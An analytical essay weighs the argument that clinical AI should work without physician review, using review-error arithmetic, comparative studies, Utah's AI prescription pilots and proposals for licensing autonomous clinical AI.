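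Some proponents of letting AI work without physician review argue that LLMs already match or outperform physicians at getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skill. They also argue that people are poor judges of when to overrule an AI that is better than they are, so physicians who review its work will introduce more errors than they correct, and patients would do better if the AI worked alone. They predict that AI will be ready for this in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, as Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

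### When a second look lowers accuracy

The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers and 90% are right. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the 1,000 wrong answers fixes 400, so the review raises accuracy as long as the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 400 of the 9,000 right answers, or about 4%. If 99.9% of the answers are right, only ten are wrong, and the same reviewer fixes four. Wrongly changing four of the 9,990 right answers would then cancel the benefit. Emanuel uses the 99.9% figure in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, to explain why doctors' corrections could come to introduce more errors than they remove.

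Let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. As the AI improves, *e* shrinks, so review will eventually lower accuracy unless reviewers almost never change a right answer to a wrong one. How close medicine is to that point depends on all three numbers in real care, and nobody has good estimates of them.

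### The evidence that AI does better alone

In one of the studies Emanuel and colleagues cite, actors played patients in 159 simulated consultations with physicians and with AMIE, a conversational LLM system from Google. Expert physicians rated how well each drew out the patient's complaints. They rated AMIE favourably in 97% of cases and the physicians in 50%, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The consultations were by text chat, which suits an LLM better than a doctor who is used to seeing and hearing patients.

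OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a rare test with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That trial had only 16 patients in each group.

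These studies compare AI with physicians, so they can't show whether review does harm. For evidence on that, Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that compared people, AI and the two together. Combining them improved results where people alone outperformed the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better. This is good evidence that adding a person to a better-performing AI doesn't automatically improve results. But the meta-analysis averages over many tasks, most of them outside medicine, and many ways of presenting the AI's answer, so it doesn't show that every form of clinical review must fail.

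A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, which is a weaker claim than saying they did worse. If physicians' checking makes no difference to accuracy, the argument for dropping it is that it wastes their time.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 reached 76%. Much of the gap may come from how the researchers and the physicians used the model. The researchers gave GPT-4 the full case and a carefully written prompt, while the physicians worked through written cases and had to question the chatbot themselves. The physicians were not given finished GPT-4 answers to approve, so the trial does not show that checking made those answers worse.

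Everett and colleagues later used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate. Physicians who had it from the start scored close to the AI alone, but didn't improve on its score. Better design therefore seems to close much of the gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared clinicians working with and without an LLM. It found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, and only two could be combined for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large loss or a large gain in accuracy.

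Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together found a clearer average improvement of 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1), but Wang and colleagues estimate that the result in a new setting could range from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Clinicians with an LLM saved no time overall, and about 26% to 36% of the documentation still had factual errors. In the studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it. These results don't support a rule that humans must always review AI output, or a rule that they never should.

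### Do physicians overrule AI too often?

Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why physicians would do a poor job of checking an AI that outperforms them. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, for which they cite the Polish colonoscopy study, although other causes could explain the fall in detection in that study.

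Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Clinicians who accept nearly everything a tool suggests rarely overrule its correct answers, so their review does little harm beyond taking up time. The Kenyan clinics had both problems at once. A hospital therefore can't tell from the general literature whether its own doctors overrule a tool too often or too seldom, but it can find out by counting the right answers they overrule and the wrong ones they accept.

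Emanuel and colleagues dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Their own case also relies partly on GPT-4 and o3, which newer models have since replaced. This difference in treatment is partly justified, because newer models will probably outperform physicians where older ones did, and may also do so where older ones didn't. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to physicians working with AI, because how well a physician works with a model also depends on the physician and the surrounding software.

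Two of the essay's four authors have a financial stake in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a reason to read all of them carefully. The financial stakes are a reason to check which studies the essay leaves out, but they don't alter the results of the 106 experiments, which other researchers ran.

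### From simulated cases to patients

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel conceded to Southwick that only a few did, and attributed this to the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment for AI that works alone. That explanation is reasonable, but the claim still needs evidence from real-world medicine.

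Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, accepts much of the argument. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him as agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he questions where those facts will come from. He points to Bean and colleagues' study, in which LLMs did well when given the full text of a scenario and much worse when members of the public described it.

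In their September reply, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that the study tested the wrong thing. The participants were passing on someone else's symptoms, and one of them described the worst headache of a person's life as a bad headache. They argue that a person who really had that headache would say so. The criticism is reasonable, but they go too far in calling the work "just a bad study". Real patients also leave things out, because they don't know what matters. The man who buys ibuprofen at the supermarket would probably not mention it to a chatbot that asked only about his heart.

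Their criticism also applies to their own evidence. They cite AMIE's results to show that AI can gather information better than physicians, but the patients in that study were actors, who were also describing somebody else's symptoms. The AMIE study does show that an LLM designed to ask follow-up questions can get much more out of a conversation than a general chatbot that waits for the user to ask them.

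Emanuel and Baker-Butler's better example is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. The AI first questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, so no human had prepared the facts for it. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made the final recommendations. The study's reviewers judged the AI's recommendations better than the physicians'.

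Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study was limited to virtual urgent care visits for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. The physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Those patients still needed a doctor, so the study supports an AI that handles easy cases and refers the rest to doctors, not one that replaces doctors entirely.

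As a reader commented under Prasad's post, in nearly all the studies where an LLM beat physicians, a person had already assembled a complete and accurate case. That left the physicians only the reasoning to correct, which is where the LLM is strongest. In a clinic, the record may contain a wrong diagnosis that someone entered ten years ago and everyone has copied since. A doctor who asks the patient about it is checking the facts of the case, which the studies had already done for both the physicians and the LLM.

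An AI with access to the patient could ask the questions instead of a doctor, and newer models are better at this. But researchers would need to test it on real records and patients, errors included.

### Better process, better outcomes?

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that a measure such as how closely clinicians follow a guideline can improve while patients do no better. He draws this lesson from decades of attempts to improve health care and cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the records but had no clear effect on treatment failure.

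The trial is a good example of that gap, but it is weak evidence against AI working alone, because every patient in it saw a clinician. The clinicians often ignored the AI's advice, so a defender of autonomous AI could even argue that they prevented the AI from helping. Settling this requires comparing the health of patients treated with and without a clinician, as Ranji asks.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that any comparison with AI has to include physicians' mistakes. They cite estimates that US doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs that experts consider inappropriate for them. AI doesn't need to be perfect to improve on this. Emanuel also told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose, so researchers would need better data on doctors as well as on AI.

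### Average accuracy and rare serious harm

A higher average score doesn't guarantee less harm. In the example with 10,000 answers and ten errors, suppose the reviewer fixes four and spoils 40 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 99.5%. But if the four errors would have caused a stroke or a death, and the 40 changes only swapped one suitable cream for another, the review still helps patients. If those 40 changes are as dangerous as the AI's errors, the review leaves patients worse off.

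The formula can account for harm if each side is multiplied by the average harm from its errors. If the AI is 99.9% accurate and an error the reviewer corrects would have done 100 times as much harm as one the reviewer introduces, the reviewer can make up to 4% of right answers wrong and still do more good than harm. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the limit is 0.04%. As with the Kenyan alerts, nobody has measured the actual ratio of harms.

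Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare physician review of AI to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features. They say these human-driven cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The comparison is useful because it is based on deaths rather than average driving quality, but no study gives an equivalent figure for AI that treats patients on its own. Crashes are also easier to count than missed diagnoses, which may be discovered months later at a different hospital, or never.

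### What else a physician does

Wachter also compares physicians to hotel doormen. Managers who think a doorman's job is just to open the door will replace him with an automatic door, and find out later that he also called taxis, recognised guests and kept strangers out. Wachter thinks that Emanuel and colleagues overlook much of what physicians do besides choosing diagnoses and treatments, and that patients will continue to value this other work.

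Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a physician in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, may cause deaths. That is a strong answer if physician review does cause deaths, but that is disputed. There is also a way to keep much of what Wachter values without letting anyone overrule a better AI. Prasad imagines that Emanuel and colleagues would prefer AI combined with a local cancer nurse, chosen for a good bedside manner, who visits the patient at home.

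The American Medical Association insists most firmly on keeping physicians involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. Patients' wishes matter, and many would refuse care from an AI, but that doesn't address the claim that AI is more accurate. Some patients might choose differently if they knew that the AI made fewer mistakes, or if the alternative was a long wait.

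### Approving each output and auditing the system

Emanuel and colleagues object to having people "in (or on) the loop" to correct an AI's errors in individual cases. A doctor who approves each output can change the patient's care, so the doctor's mistakes can affect the patient too. In an audit, by contrast, someone examines a sample of outputs, usually afterwards, and uses the results to decide whether to fix, restrict or switch off the system.

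An auditor's false alarms do far less damage than the same false alarms from a doctor with the power to overrule the AI. By the time an auditor wrongly judges a prescription unsuitable, the patient has already had the right cream. A second auditor can look at the case before anyone changes the software, and one mistaken opinion among several hundred has little effect. An audit can still do harm if it leads a hospital to suspend an AI that is better than its doctors, but the hospital can wait for strong evidence before deciding.

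So even if the argument is entirely right, it only counts against having people approve each output, not against audits. Emanuel himself says that AI systems will inevitably make mistakes. A system that is right 99.9% of the time on average could be wrong far more often for pregnant patients, or after an update, and the high average would hide this.

An audit comes too late to help the patient whose output was wrong. This may be unacceptable when an error could kill, even if having a person approve each output before it is used lowers average accuracy, but it is much easier to accept for a mild skin complaint.

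Auditors also need a way to tell who was right when they disagree with an AI that may be better than they are. Utah's first experiment with AI prescriptions shows the difficulty. An AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. A physician must verify the AI's decision for the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that about 10% are randomly selected for review, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

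In the first five months of Doctronic's Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Most of the AI's apparent mistakes were therefore disagreements between doctors. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

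The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more cases. That would spare some patients an unnecessary referral, but it would also replace some harmless errors with potentially harmful ones, so the earlier reviews would no longer apply to the system in use.

Judging an AI by how often it agrees with physicians can penalize an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose physicians are right in 90% of cases and the AI in 98%. They must disagree in at least 8% of cases, so their agreement can't exceed 92%. A regulator who required 95% agreement would reject this AI and accept one that copied the physicians' mistakes. Cases with known answers, or records of what later happened to each patient, would be a better standard than one physician's opinion.

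### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began letting an AI issue first prescriptions as well as renewals. The company, Nolla Health, treats mild to moderate acne in adults for $4.99 a month. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The AI can choose only from approved treatment pathways, which include creams and other treatments applied to the skin but no tablets, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

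Review becomes lighter in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. From then on, a physician reviews only a sample each week.

Accounts of how physicians check the prescriptions conflict. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's post, describes two physicians independently approving each prescription in the first stage, reviews of every case at least weekly in the second and a 10% sample each month in the third. In that version, a physician also reviews every case with a side effect or an escalation.

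The company says it can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The company also says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

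The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement. It bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI's outputs cause, so patients don't give up their right to sue when they get a cheap prescription. But Utah can waive only its own laws, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA permission before the pilot started.

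Acne is a sensible place to start because creams seldom do serious harm and a patient whose skin gets worse will usually notice. The more dangerous mistakes, such as treating a skin cancer as a spot or prescribing a pregnant woman a cream she should avoid, are rare, so they are the ones a few hundred cases are least likely to reveal.

### How much do 100 good cases prove?

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. At a 3% rate, each prescription has a 97% chance of being free of serious error, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. That is unlikely but possible, and at any higher rate an error-free record would be even less likely.

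The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for events that have not occurred in *n* cases. It puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate at about 3 divided by *n*. For 500 cases without an event, the limit is 0.6%. Some accounts suggest that the second stage of the pilot covers 500 patients in addition to the first 100, which would lower the limit to 0.5% if no event occurred in any of the 600.

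The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers notice every error | Highest plausible rate if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The true rate may be far below these limits, and probably is for acne creams. But at a rate of 0.6%, a company that treated 100,000 people would make 600 serious errors, and the first 500 cases can't rule out that rate. For a drug that could kill, a regulator might want to know that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases with no serious error.

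The limits also apply only to the same software and the same kind of patient. Nolla's medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. Results from the adults in the pilot would provide little evidence about these younger patients, so the count should start again for them. It should also start again after a major change to the model.

Evidence builds up more slowly once physicians review only a sample of cases. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of which contain a serious error, and physicians review a random 10%. In about 59% of months, the sample will include none of the five errors. Checking every case with a side effect will help catch errors that patients can feel, but not a cancer that looks like a spot.

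Requiring no serious adverse events is weaker than requiring no serious errors. Most errors do no lasting damage, and others do damage that takes longer than eight weeks to appear. A company could therefore pass the test with an error rate that would eventually hurt somebody.

Utah's pilots also lack a comparison group. The company could test whether a physician's approval helps by randomly sending some prescriptions out directly and others through a physician, then comparing how the patients do. It could start by reviewing the changes physicians make in the first 100 cases. If they change six prescriptions and an independent panel thinks four were better before, approval is making care worse. If most of the changes prevent real errors, dropping approval after 100 patients would be too soon.

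Utah's Doctronic pilot shows how slowly evidence can arrive. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, and a physician still authorised every renewal, according to the state's update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage. In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension.

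### A licence for AI

Emanuel and Wachter disagree about physicians' future role, but they agree on how to regulate AI that works without physicians. They and the economist Alon Bergman proposed licensing such AI in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026).

Bergman explains the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough over a set number of patients, it would receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting. For example, it could question patients and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would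 still have to sign any prescription. The licence would last a year or two, and the AI would be monitored throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department to run the scheme. Developers would pay fees to support the office, and its certificates would bind the states. Hospitals and clinics would still have to validate the AI on their own patients and arrange for it to hand over cases outside its scope.

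The exam is the weakest part of the proposal. LLMs already do well on such questions, and a model can score well despite serious faults such as sycophancy. The period of supervised work tests more of what matters, if it is long enough. The rule of three applies to the number of patients required, and a number that is adequate for sore throats would be far too small for blood thinners.

The comparison with a human doctor also fails in two ways. A doctor with a dangerous habit harms only their own patients, while a fault in an AI can simultaneously affect every clinic that uses it. A developer can also replace the model several times before its licence is due for renewal, so the licence would have to apply to a particular version or require new tests after each major update.

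Some states may act before Congress does. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license clinical AI according to its role and the risk of the condition it treats. Under the bill, regulations must not protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Bergman would prefer that a federal office certify competence and that states concentrate on supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. If each state set its own test, a company whose AI failed in one state could offer it in another.
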